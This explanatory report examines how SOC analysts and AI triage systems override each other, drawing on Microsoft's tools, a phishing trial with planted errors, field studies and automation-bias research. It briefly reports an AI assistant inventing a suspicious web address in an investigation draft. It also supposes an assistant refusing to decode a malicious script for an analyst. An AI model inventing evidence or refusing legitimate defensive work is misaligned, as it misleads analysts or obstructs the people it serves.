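# Decision override in human-AI cybersecurity teams: when analysts and AI systems reject each other's recommendations

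## What counts as an override in a security operations center?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its work begins with an alert, a notice from a detection tool that some activity may be an attack. Analysts then triage the alert, which means deciding whether it is malicious or harmless and how urgently to act on it. Software has long produced the alerts while people did most of the triage, but AI systems now do some of the triage as well. Some give the analyst a verdict, a judgment that an item is malicious or harmless, while others close alerts, block logins or cut off machines without waiting for a person. An override is a decision by either the analyst or the AI system to set aside the other's verdict, recommendation or action.

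### One suspicious login, from detection to containment

Suppose an attacker runs a password spray, trying a few common passwords against every account in a company, and one of them works. The attacker signs in as an accountant at three in the morning, from a country where the accountant has never worked. Microsoft sells tools for every stage of what follows, and its documentation describes who can do what at each stage. This shows which overrides are possible, but not how often they happen.

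The detection tool acts first. Microsoft Entra ID Protection estimates the sign-in risk, which Microsoft defines as the likelihood that a login request does not come from the account's owner. A policy that the company's administrators switched on sets the response. Under the recommended settings, the policy responds to a medium or high risk by requiring multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a prompt on a phone, and blocks anyone who has never registered for it. The system can therefore override a person's attempt to sign in. That person is usually an attacker or an employee on holiday, but can also be an administrator who needs to fix something, so Microsoft recommends excluding emergency accounts from the policy.

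The tool can also reverse its own verdict. If it later classifies the detection as a false alarm, or if the user passes the authentication prompt, it dismisses the risk and displays the note "AI confirmed sign-in safe", according to Microsoft's guide to the risk reports. This doesn't override anyone, because no person has judged the login yet. But an analyst who would have disagreed is then less likely to review it.

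If the risk remains, an alert reaches the SOC. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labor, in which Tier 1 analysts do initial triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and do forensics. Analysts work mainly from a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers and correlates records from across the organization. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software adds evidence from individual machines.

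An AI agent may triage the alert before any analyst does. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts automatically when a supported alert appears, and a preview version covers accounts compromised after a password spray. According to Microsoft, the agent resolves an alert that it classifies as a false alarm, which sets aside the detection tool's warning. If it classifies the alert as a real threat, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. It records its reasons in both cases.

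The analyst can override the agent by changing an alert's classification. Alerts the agent classifies as malicious appear in her queue, but those it classifies as harmless are closed, so she has to go back and look for them. A SOC that lets these closures stand without human review follows a resolve-benign rule. When she corrects the classification of a reported email, she can also give the agent a lesson to apply to similar cases, but for a login alert she can only correct the classification.

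Suppose the agent marks a login as a real threat. Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risk tells the analyst to check whether the application, device, location and network address are normal for this user. It also tells her to ask the user about the login, bearing in mind that the attacker may control the user's email or chat. She can then confirm the login as compromised, which accepts the warning, or confirm it as safe, which overrides it. She can also dismiss the risk, an option for activity that was suspicious but had an innocent cause, such as a penetration test (a mock attack that the company ordered).

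Containment means cutting off a device, account or address to stop a suspected attack from spreading, and here the AI system can again act before the analyst does. According to Microsoft, its automatic attack disruption can suspend an account it classifies as compromised, or block all traffic to and from a device. If the analyst has already confirmed the accountant's login as safe, the suspension overrides the analyst's decision. If the analyst has not yet reviewed the case, the suspension is not an override because there is no decision to reject. The analyst can in turn override the system by re-enabling the account, since Microsoft lets the security team undo every automatic action.

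### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Whether any of these overrides helps depends on how often the AI is right, which takes more than one number to describe. The counts below are invented, for an AI system that has judged 10,000 alerts.

| | AI verdict: malicious | AI verdict: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Actually harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
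| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are malicious, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The 10 malicious alerts that the AI judged harmless are false negatives, or missed attacks. The 198 harmless alerts that it judged malicious are false positives. Recall, which some studies call sensitivity, is the share of malicious items that the AI judges malicious, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of malicious verdicts that are correct, here 90 of 288, or 31%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the AI judges malicious, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%.

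Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a system's usefulness when attacks are rare. This system is right on 97.9% of the alerts, but one that labeled every alert harmless would be right on 99% and catch no attacks.

Real base rates can be far lower than 1%. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement in one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. If the same AI screened a million alerts at that base rate, with the same recall and false positive rate, it would still find 90 of the 100 attacks, but it would also raise 19,998 false alarms. Precision would fall from 31% to under 0.5%, or one real attack in every 223 warnings, which would give the analyst good reason to doubt any single warning.

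### The four outcomes, and their mirror image

An analyst can accept or reject an AI system's advice, and the advice can be right or wrong. Of these four outcomes, only the two rejections are overrides. The same classification applies when the system allows or stops an analyst's action.

| | The other party goes along | The other party overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict is right | Analyst acts on a true warning | Analyst marks a real intrusion as safe |
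| AI verdict is wrong | Analyst accepts an all-clear and the attacker stays | Analyst reopens a closed alert and finds the attacker |
| Operator is right | System lets an administrator in to repair the damage | System locks that administrator out |
| Operator is wrong | System lets an analyst re-enable a stolen account | System suspends the stolen account again |

Errors in the left-hand column leave no record of disagreement, so a SOC that reviews only its overrides will never examine the wrong all-clears that both the analyst and the AI system accepted. The harm also depends on which kind of error they accepted. A wrong all-clear leaves an attacker inside the network, while a wrong warning locks the accountant out of her account for a morning.

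A system can stop an operator by blocking an action before it happens, containing an account or device already in use, or refusing a request. Refusals come mostly from AI assistants built on language models. For example, an assistant might decline to decode a malicious script for an analyst because the request resembles a hacker's. With blocks and containment, it can be unclear who is overriding whom. An analyst rejects a verdict after seeing it, but a block usually carries out a policy that somebody in the organization approved long before, so the machine may be enforcing an old human decision against a new one. This still counts as an override because the system has set aside the operator's decision, but the author of the policy shares responsibility for the result.

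### Unread alerts and standing rules

An analyst overrides an alert only by considering it and deciding against it. An ignored alert is therefore not an override, although it can look much like a rejected one in a SOC's records because nobody acted on the warning in either case. Ndichu and colleagues measure ignored alerts separately with the uninvestigated rate, which is the share of all alerts on which no analyst made any decision.

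That share seems to be large. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts it at nearly half of all alerts in many organizations. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey which found that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated. The survey was by Dropzone AI, which sells AI investigation tools to SOCs and so benefits from a high figure. Neither figure should be counted as analysts disagreeing with their tools, but some cases are less clear. Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded analysts who skim by severity score. An analyst who never opens alerts marked "low" has made a sort of decision about those alerts as a group, but not about any particular one.

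Other decisions reject a tool's output in advance. An exclusion makes a security tool ignore a named file, program or behavior from then on. In the accountant's case, an analyst might find that the odd login location was the company's own VPN, a service that routes staff traffic through another network. Microsoft's guide then recommends confirming the login as safe and adding the VPN's addresses to a list of known locations. Confirming the login settles that one case, while the list affects every later login from those addresses, including any by an attacker who has got into the VPN. Microsoft also lets administrators exempt chosen accounts from automated containment, but advises against it because exemptions weaken protection against serious attacks.

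A button that seems to record a single decision can also set a standing rule. "Confirm safe" instructs Microsoft's system not to treat similar logins as risky in future, whereas "dismiss" lets it keep assessing them. An analyst who picks the wrong button may create a small exclusion without meaning to.

Monitor mode affects more decisions, because the tool reports what it detects but blocks nothing. Microsoft says its "report-only" mode for login policies evaluates a policy at each sign-in and logs the result without enforcing it. Administrators use the mode to find out whom a new policy would lock out before they turn it on. If they never turn it on, none of the blocks it would have made take place, even though no analyst has rejected any of them.

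### Misuse and disuse

Research on these choices predates AI in security by decades. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they commonly traced to false alarms. They wrote that false alarms often arise because designers set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate. The fall in precision from 31% to under half a percent is an example of this problem. A 2001 US Army report, *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues), used the same distinction and noted that research had found human operators often doing both.

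Most discussion now uses two narrower terms, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, including when the recommendation is wrong. It is a form of misuse and corresponds to the table cell where the analyst accepts a false all-clear. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. It is a form of disuse, but it is hard to prove because proving it requires comparing the algorithm's accuracy with the person's.

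Rejecting a single warning therefore doesn't show aversion, even if the warning was true. With the counts in the first table, an analyst who rejected all 288 malicious verdicts would be right 198 times, or more than two-thirds of the time. Her doubt about any one warning would be reasonable, but rejecting them all would let 90 attacks through.

### How SOCs use AI in 2026

Two surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training company, describe current practice broadly. Both rely on practitioners' accounts of their own workplaces, and vendors sponsored both. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports responses from 444 people in monitoring or security operations roles. AI or machine learning is a defined part of SOC operations for 36% of them, and another 43% use such tools outside the defined workflow. When analysts consult AI informally, the SOC may well have no record of what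 the AI advised, and so no way to know when they overrode it. Horizon3.ai sponsored the survey, and Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* page lists Dataminr as a sponsor too.

The other survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), asked about AI directly and found that 78% of practitioners' organizations actively use it in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025. The sample favors adopters, since all 536 respondents came from organizations that use AI or plan to. Among those already using it, only 27% call their deployment mature production, and only 7% let AI operate with very little oversight.

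Security teams have reported more problems with AI as they use it more. In the same survey, 63% of respondents saw significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. They complained of false positives, trouble recognizing new threats, and confident output that was wrong. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in the survey, thinks teams are finally running AI at a large enough scale to see its faults, so the tools may not have gotten worse. When asked how often an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction over the past year, 32% said never, 23% said one to five times, 20% said six to ten times, and 22% said more than ten times.

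Trust varies with the task. If no human were involved, 49% would be confident in AI to classify threats and 37% to triage alerts, but only 30% to confirm that a threat is real. The triage agent makes that last judgment when it marks the accountant's login as a true positive.

The SANS Institute (2026) lists fourteen sponsors for the AI survey, including Microsoft, Google, Datadog and Fortinet. Bromiley works at Prophet Security, another vendor. Companies that sell AI benefit more from high adoption figures than from a finding that most users see serious faults, so the 63% figure for faults is somewhat easier to believe than the 78% figure for adoption.

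The misdirection figures count only wrong advice that a team followed and later recognized as wrong, which is part of one cell of the table. They omit true warnings that analysts rejected. They also omit missed attacks that nobody has found. Few teams could supply the missing numbers. In Bromiley's survey, 45% of respondents judge their AI by the time and money it saves, and 25% track its recall.

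## Do analysts notice when the AI wrongly calls an attack harmless?

Analysts often don't notice. In the most direct test so far, professional analysts who saw an AI system wrongly call attacks harmless missed 46% of them, while analysts working without AI missed 17%. Measuring this takes an experiment in which researchers plant the AI's errors, because nobody knows which closed alerts in ordinary SOC records were really attacks. Both figures come from a single trial, and the other evidence is weaker: records from one working SOC, interviews with practitioners, experiments on students, and research from outside security.

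### A phishing trial with planted errors

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft AI system that judges emails which employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works at Microsoft. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company, and Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) received the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
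- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation of it. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) received the emails in the same order as the aware group, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI system had sorted the queue.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to construct mistakes for analysts to catch. To make a false all-clear, Bono took a malicious email, switched the agent's verdict to harmless and attached the explanation from a similar harmless email. For instance, a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono made ten false all-clears and, by the reverse method, five false alarms,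 and made sure that no borrowed explanation obviously conflicted with its email.

Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent correctly labeled four attacks and 19 harmless emails, but it marked one attack as harmless and one harmless email as malicious. Its precision and recall were therefore both 80%, which Bono says is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. Bono also told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct. At those rates, an analyst would expect one missed attack among the 20 emails marked harmless, and the queue did contain one.

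For each email, the analysts could open screenshots, the message text, a list of links and cleaned attachments. They then chose "malicious" or "non-malicious" and could not go back. Correctly identifying an attack earned four points and correctly identifying a harmless email earned one, because a missed attack costs a company more than a false alarm. Bono ranked people on accuracy and speed combined and paid the top tenth $85, while those who finished in good faith but outside the top 30% received $35. Analysts who checked everything slowly would have earned less, which created time pressure similar to that in a real SOC, where slow analysts fall behind the queue.

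### False all-clears and false alarms

The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its results show how analysts judge the same kinds of email unaided.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's decision | Aware group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly called malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 6 points (not significant) |
| Harmless, correctly called harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% | 21 points (p = 0.009) |
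| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 6 points (not significant) |
| Attack, wrongly called harmless | Harmless | 46% | 17% | 29 points (p = 0.001) |

Each analyst saw only one false all-clear, so the last row compares about 26 of 56 people with 9 of 52. These numbers are small, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide.

The agent's malicious verdicts had little measurable effect on the analysts. More than half of the aware group confirmed the false alarm, but nearly as many people in the control group made the same mistake without any AI. Bono concludes that analysts do not automatically accept the agent's malicious verdicts. That is a fair reading, but a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

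The AI's harmless verdicts had a large effect on analysts, and mostly a good one when the verdicts were correct. Unaided analysts flagged 35% of the harmless emails as attacks, compared with 14% in the aware group. But the aware group's readiness to accept these verdicts also led them to miss attacks that the AI wrongly called harmless.

The aware group agreed with 86% of the AI's correct all-clears and 46% of its false ones, a gap of 40 points. The control group, which worked without the AI, called 65% of those harmless emails and 17% of those attacks harmless, a gap of 48 points. So the aware analysts were still reading the emails and could tell the two kinds apart nearly as well. The AI's verdict seems mainly to have made them more willing to call any email harmless.

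It is unclear why an all-clear would sway people more than a warning. The analysts had heard that harmless verdicts were more reliable, so it was reasonable to defer to them somewhat more. They also reviewed the emails marked harmless last, after the five flagged ones, and may have relaxed once they thought the dangerous part was over. Error rates from the blind group, which reviewed the emails in the same order without verdicts, could have helped separate these two explanations, but Bono doesn't report them.

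The aware group spent 53% more time than the control group on each malicious email, which Bono takes as a sign that analysts used the agent to direct their effort. But the order of the emails may also explain some of this difference, because most of the aware group's malicious emails were at the front of the queue, where people who are new to a task tend to be slow. The aware group's time savings on harmless emails (24%) and across the whole queue (11%) were not statistically significant.

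### Should anyone review the harmless pile?

Microsoft's agent already follows a resolve-benign rule, which means nobody reviews the emails it judges harmless. Bono argues that the trial supports this rule because analysts who see a harmless verdict usually agree with it, so having them check those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

Analysts could save substantial time by skipping the emails the agent called harmless. To estimate the gain, Bono combined the aware group's decisions on flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest. If 12% of emails were malicious and the agent made no errors, analysts would have found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. If 20% were malicious and the agent had 80% precision and recall, they would have found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping the emails called harmless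 and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

The claim about protection is weaker. Analysts who had seen the false all-clear still caught 54% of the planted misses, while the rule would have caught none. The value of a reviewer with that catch rate depends on how many attacks the agent misses and how much damage each one does, but it isn't negligible.

Bono also reports that the rule caused no significant loss of recall. With the less accurate agent, recall was 70% under the rule and 79% in the control group, a difference Bono puts at four points after adjusting for the analysts' experience (p = 0.497). One of the trial's opening questions was whether recall would stay within about three points of its level in manual work, and a non-significant result in a sample this small can't establish that it did. Recall rose to 88% under the rule in the scenario where the agent made no mistakes,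 but there the agent had missed no attacks for the rule to let through.

Automatically closing the reports that the agent judges harmless looks best where the agent misses very few attacks and there are many harmless reports. It also looks better when compared with what SOCs would otherwise do. Fuchs estimates that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organizations. If so, many SOCs that decline to close alerts automatically will leave many of them unread anyway. A SOC could also send a sample of the closed emails to analysts who do not see the agent's verdict. Unaided analysts missed only 17% of the planted attacks, though they would also raise many more false alarms.

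### Reasons to doubt the 46%

The false all-clear figure is unflattering to Microsoft, which sells the agent and employs Bono, who tested it. Bono uses the figure to argue for the way the product already works, so the company's interest is more reason to question that conclusion than the figure itself.

The planted errors are a bigger problem because they were ordinary phishing emails with the wrong label. The agent had originally judged all of them correctly, and the control group caught 83% of the planted misses, about the same as the 82% it caught of the other attacks. Attacks that an AI system misses in practice are more likely to be unusual or well disguised, and may fool people too. If so, analysts would catch fewer than 54% of them. The borrowed explanations could bias the result the other way, because a real explanation for a wrong verdict might contain a claim that the email plainly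 contradicts, and Bono had deliberately avoided such giveaways.

Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, reasoning that they would have done better by guessing. The blind group lost six people this way, the control group four and the aware group three. Bono says the exclusions do not affect the qualitative results.

The participants were also using the agent for the first time, and habits may form later. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports that people in a simulated triage task often came to accept almost every recommendation after an early run of correct ones. If working analysts do the same, months with a mostly accurate agent would raise the miss rate above 46%. This evidence is thin, because Malamas and Koutras don't give the number of participants, and not all were professional analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same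 alerts in the same order, which is hard to reconcile with their comparison between people the system misled early and people it did not.

### All-clears in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of how experienced analysts used an AI assistant on real alerts, though it cannot show whether their decisions were right. The researchers built the assistant for a university's SOC, where two of them worked as analysts. The assistant investigated an alert, drafted a report and gave a verdict, and a human analyst then wrote the final report and closed the ticket. Six analysts with at least six months' experience used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets.

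The assistant called 38 tickets benign, and the published counts imply that the analysts closed all 38 as benign. They were much more willing to call a ticket benign when the assistant had not. Of the 40 tickets the assistant called uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. In all seven outright disagreements, the assistant said malicious and the analyst said benign.

This is consistent with the trial, where analysts used their own judgment on warnings but relied on the AI's all-clears. It is equally consistent with the assistant having made no mistakes. Most alerts in any SOC are harmless, the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant, and the 38 all-clears may all have been correct. Nobody independently re-examined them.

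Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the worry about overtrust, because analysts read the drafts, changed verdicts and caught mistakes. For example, one analyst asked where a suspicious web address in a draft had come from, and it turned out that the assistant had invented it. The analyst was vigilant, but the invented address suggested an attack. An analyst who is good at questioning evidence of an attack may still not ask what evidence is missing when the assistant says there was no attack.

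Practitioners worry that relying too much on AI will lead analysts to miss attacks. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from SOCs in 17 organizations and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance was rated highest in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. The researchers had put over-reliance on the list themselves, so the ranking is weak evidence of what practitioners would have raised unprompted. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. One SOC manager said that people come to trust a model in daily life, then use it at work, find that it does fine, and one day skip the review, "and then they skip it again and again".

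Most interviewees wanted language models to err toward false alarms and leave the final check to a person. The phishing trial partly supports this preference, because analysts handled the agent's warnings about as well as they would have without the agent. But SOCs are also under pressure to limit false alarms. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of 48 articles, lists a low false positive rate among its requirements for automated tools because analysts already have too many alerts, yet it also describes missed attacks as unacceptable. Unless a tool gets better at telling attacks from harmless activity, it can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

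### Does a more reliable system make people check less?

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and treats it as harmless by not raising an alert. Three experiments at San José State University varied the reliability of such a system and measured students' general attention and performance. They did not measure how students responded to particular attacks the system missed, and their results conflict.

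In *Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security* (Cain, 2016), 101 first-year psychology students looked for attacks in a list of network events with the help of a simulated detection system. The system was 60% reliable for one group and 97.25% reliable for the other, and Cain told each group how reliable its system was. Students could click on any event for more detail, and Cain counted the clicks as a measure of checking. Students with the less reliable system averaged about 397 clicks, compared with about 188 for those with the more reliable one.

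It is reasonable to check less when a system misses only 3% of attacks than when it misses 40%, because there is less to find. Checking less becomes a problem if people then miss attacks they would otherwise have found, but Cain found no significant difference in how well the two groups detected attacks. In both groups, the students were on average worse than the system at telling attacks from normal events. Surprisingly, students with the more reliable system reported trusting it less. Cain suggests that they spent too little time on the task to form any trust, and that some may not have understood which part of the display was the detection system.

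Brown, Christensen and Schuster (2017), in *An investigation of trust in a cyber security tool*, used a similar monitoring task with undergraduates and a software agent that was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable. This time trust rose with reliability, but performance fell, which the researchers had not expected. A student who copied the 100% reliable agent should have done very well.

Cooke (2019), in *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation and Reliability*, ran the largest of the three studies, with 172 psychology students and reliability levels of 60%, 80% and 95%. Events appeared every two or three seconds, and students had to spot each attack and name its type before the next event arrived. Reliability made no difference to performance or to awareness of what was happening on the network, probably because the task was too hard for anyone to do well. Students caught 36% to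 39% of attacks at each reliability level and averaged about 5% on the questions testing their awareness. Cooke also varied the type of detection system, but students caught only 45% of attacks even with the best type. Cooke recommended that future studies use phishing emails instead, since students at least know what those look like.

The three studies are less independent than they seem, since Schuster co-wrote one and sat on the thesis committees for the other two. The clearest finding, from Cain's study, is that people check less when they believe a system is reliable. The studies give little reason to think that results from psychology students apply to analysts.

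### Expertise and realistic tasks

Experts may resist bad advice better than students. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why studies of AI advice disagree about automation bias. They counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in or knowledge of their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant expertise but gave them work unlike their real jobs. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a realistic version of their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

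Ziadeh and Knoche think motivation explains much of the pattern, because people who gain nothing from careful work do the minimum. A comparison in *What is Human in Judgment? (2026)* is consistent with this. The study tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. When the AI was wrong on easy items, an estimated 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow it. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but so may other differences between people who enter a military academy and people who don't.

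Bono's trial suggests that expertise alone does not protect analysts from false all-clears. The participants were professional analysts, the emails were real, and good work earned more money, yet false all-clears still raised the miss rate by 29 points. However, no real network was at risk, and no analyst would have to explain a missed attack to a manager. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Of these, only the task in the trial closely resembled real work.

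Experience did not help in the trial either. Analysts with less than a year of experience had recall eight to nine points higher than the others. Bono suggests this is because junior analysts spend more of their day on reported phishing emails. If so, recent practice at the task may matter more than seniority, which raises the question of whether analysts get worse when they stop practicing.

### Losing the skill to disagree

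An analyst can only catch a false all-clear by judging the evidence independently, and people may lose that ability if they rarely use it. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, argue that SOC analysts who use automated aids face this risk and may come to rely on a tool even when other information contradicts it. To adopt automation safely, they recommend matching it to particular tasks and processes, regularly appraising how well it performs, and training analysts in how the systems work. They base their concern on research into automation in general and do not measure any loss of skill.

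Newcomers may never acquire the skill at all. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security (2026)* warns that automating entry-level work could remove the tasks they learn from. It cites Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which observed that automated systems of the time relied on monitoring by people who had once done the work by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

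In phishing triage, a resolve-benign rule could leave junior analysts with little practice at telling an ordinary newsletter from a good imitation, because they would see only the emails that the AI had flagged. They would need that skill to find an attack the AI had missed. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed compared the problem to map reading, which few people can still do, and expected it to become "exponentially worse over time".

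AI can also help train staff. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told the same researchers that it now uses a language model to write training material for new staff, who start work much sooner as a result. This doesn't show that they can work without the tool, however.

Analysts may not want the shared work that would keep them in practice. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred entirely human or fully automated tasks to anything in between.

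At the university SOC, one of the heaviest users of the assistant said it took over boring procedural work and left more time to analyze tickets in depth. That deeper analysis might build skill, but near the end of the study the same analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Banstola and colleagues did not test how well that analyst could still triage without it.

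## Why do analysts reject warnings that are right?

Most warnings analysts see are wrong or have an innocent cause, so rejecting one is usually correct, and a true warning can look just like the rest. Analysts also know their own network, which makes it easy to think of a harmless reason for an alert. A tool that makes a mistake early may lose their trust for a long time, even if it then improves. The evidence for these explanations comes from interviews and surveys of security staff, one experiment with mostly student participants, a simulation with few published details, and research on pilots, drivers and military cadets.

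### Acting on a warning and trusting silence

An analyst who accepts a tool's all-clears too readily may still reject its warnings. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance, the tendency to perform the action an alert calls for, from reliance, the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the two as somewhat independent, with different factors affecting each.

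False alarms give analysts a reason to stop acting on warnings, while misses give them a reason to stop trusting all-clears and look for themselves. The invented AI system described earlier gave 288 warnings, 90 of them for real attacks, and 9,712 all-clears, 10 of them wrong. Its warnings are right 31% of the time and its all-clears 99.9% of the time, so an analyst has good reason to doubt a warning and trust an all-clear. If the false alarms double, warnings are right only 19% of the time, but all-clears are about as reliable as before. If the misses double instead, warnings are still right 29% of the time, but an all-clear is twice as likely to be wrong.

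Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* by giving different monitoring aids to two groups of pilots. Both aids were 60% reliable, but one tended to give false alerts and the other tended to miss faults. The results fitted the distinction between compliance and reliance, so a single accuracy figure can't predict how people will respond to a tool.

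Compliance and reliance are not fully separate, however. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley asked whether false alarms are worse than misses in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). In some experiments they were, because false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. In others, each kind of error affected both responses, but to different degrees.

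An analyst in a SOC who checks a false alarm finds out that it was false, and this may happen many times in a shift, but she seldom finds out about a miss. Her experience will therefore tend to make her doubt warnings without making her doubt the system when it gives no warning. The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial also relied more on all-clears than on warnings, but they were new to the tool, so experience with it can't be the reason.

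### Do false alarms make analysts miss attacks?

This worry is usually called the cry wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes it to cautious design. Designers set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses few critical events. Most alarms then turn out to be false, so operators lose trust and respond more slowly or less often.

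People may also act on alarms about as often as they expect the alarms to be right. In experiments outside security, operators who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on roughly that share of alarms. This can be a bad strategy, because someone who acts on a quarter of the alarms without knowing which are true will miss about three-quarters of the real events.

*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), a concept paper, takes for granted that tired operators currently ignore displays that give repeated false alarms. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) noted that researchers had often claimed, without testing it, that false alarms hurt analysts' performance, so they ran an experiment.

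Participants played a junior analyst reviewing "impossible travel" alarms, which an intrusion detection system raises when one account logs in from two cities too quickly for anyone to have made the trip. One alarm, for example, showed logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Each alarm listed the two cities, the successful and failed logins from each, the type of internet provider, the time between logins, and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN. Participants either escalated the alarm to a senior colleague or dismissed it, and they could consult a playbook with typical travel times and advice on innocent causes.

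The 52 participants came from the University of North Carolina Wilmington and its contacts. In an earlier report of the same experiment, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) classed 38 of them as novices and only two as having cybersecurity experience. Each person judged 50 alarms, of which half were false in one group and 86% were false in the other. Participants were not told how reliable the system was or whether their answers were correct. Layman and Roden discarded the results of one person who failed an attention check.

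| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 25 | 26 |
| True alarms shown | 25 | 7 |
| False alarms shown | 25 | 43 |
| Median recall | 83% | 86% |
| Mean recall | 78% | 69% |
| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Mean share of correct decisions | 75% | 76% |
| Median time on task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

If people stop responding to a system that often raises false alarms, the second group should have missed more of the true alarms. Its mean recall was nine points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). An experiment this small could easily fail to detect a real decline.

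Median precision was 47 percentage points lower in the second group, which saw many more false alarms and few true ones. The lower figure doesn't mean its members judged alarms less well. The published averages imply that they escalated about 23% of the false alarms they saw, compared with about 28% in the first group. If the first group had judged the second group's alarms with its own error rates, its precision would have been about 31%. The extra false escalations would still waste a senior analyst's time.

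The second group also took 40% longer, which fits the idea that people check more when they distrust a system. But the groups may have differed from the start. Layman and Roden describe the assignment as random, although Roden reports accidentally putting all 20 students from one class session into the first group. Most of the volunteers from outside the classes were in the second group, and volunteers averaged 23.6 minutes, compared with 16.7 for all participants.

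The recall result also depends on which alarms count as true. Roden originally counted only two true alarms in the second group's set, which gave that group a mean recall of 98%, compared with 84% for the first group. The later paper counts seven, and by that count the second group's mean recall is lower than the first group's.

So the experiment supports only part of the cry wolf account. False alarms took up time and led to needless escalations, but they did not clearly make people miss attacks. The task lasted about 15 minutes, too short for the fatigue of a real job to set in, and participants faced no penalty for escalating an alarm. One person in the second group reported escalating doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

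The effect may also appear only when attacks are rarer. Layman and Roden cite a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Research on drivers is mixed too. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports results consistent with false alarms lowering compliance, but its participants ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability. Some other driving studies found similar compliance at different false alarm rates.

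### Alarms with an innocent explanation

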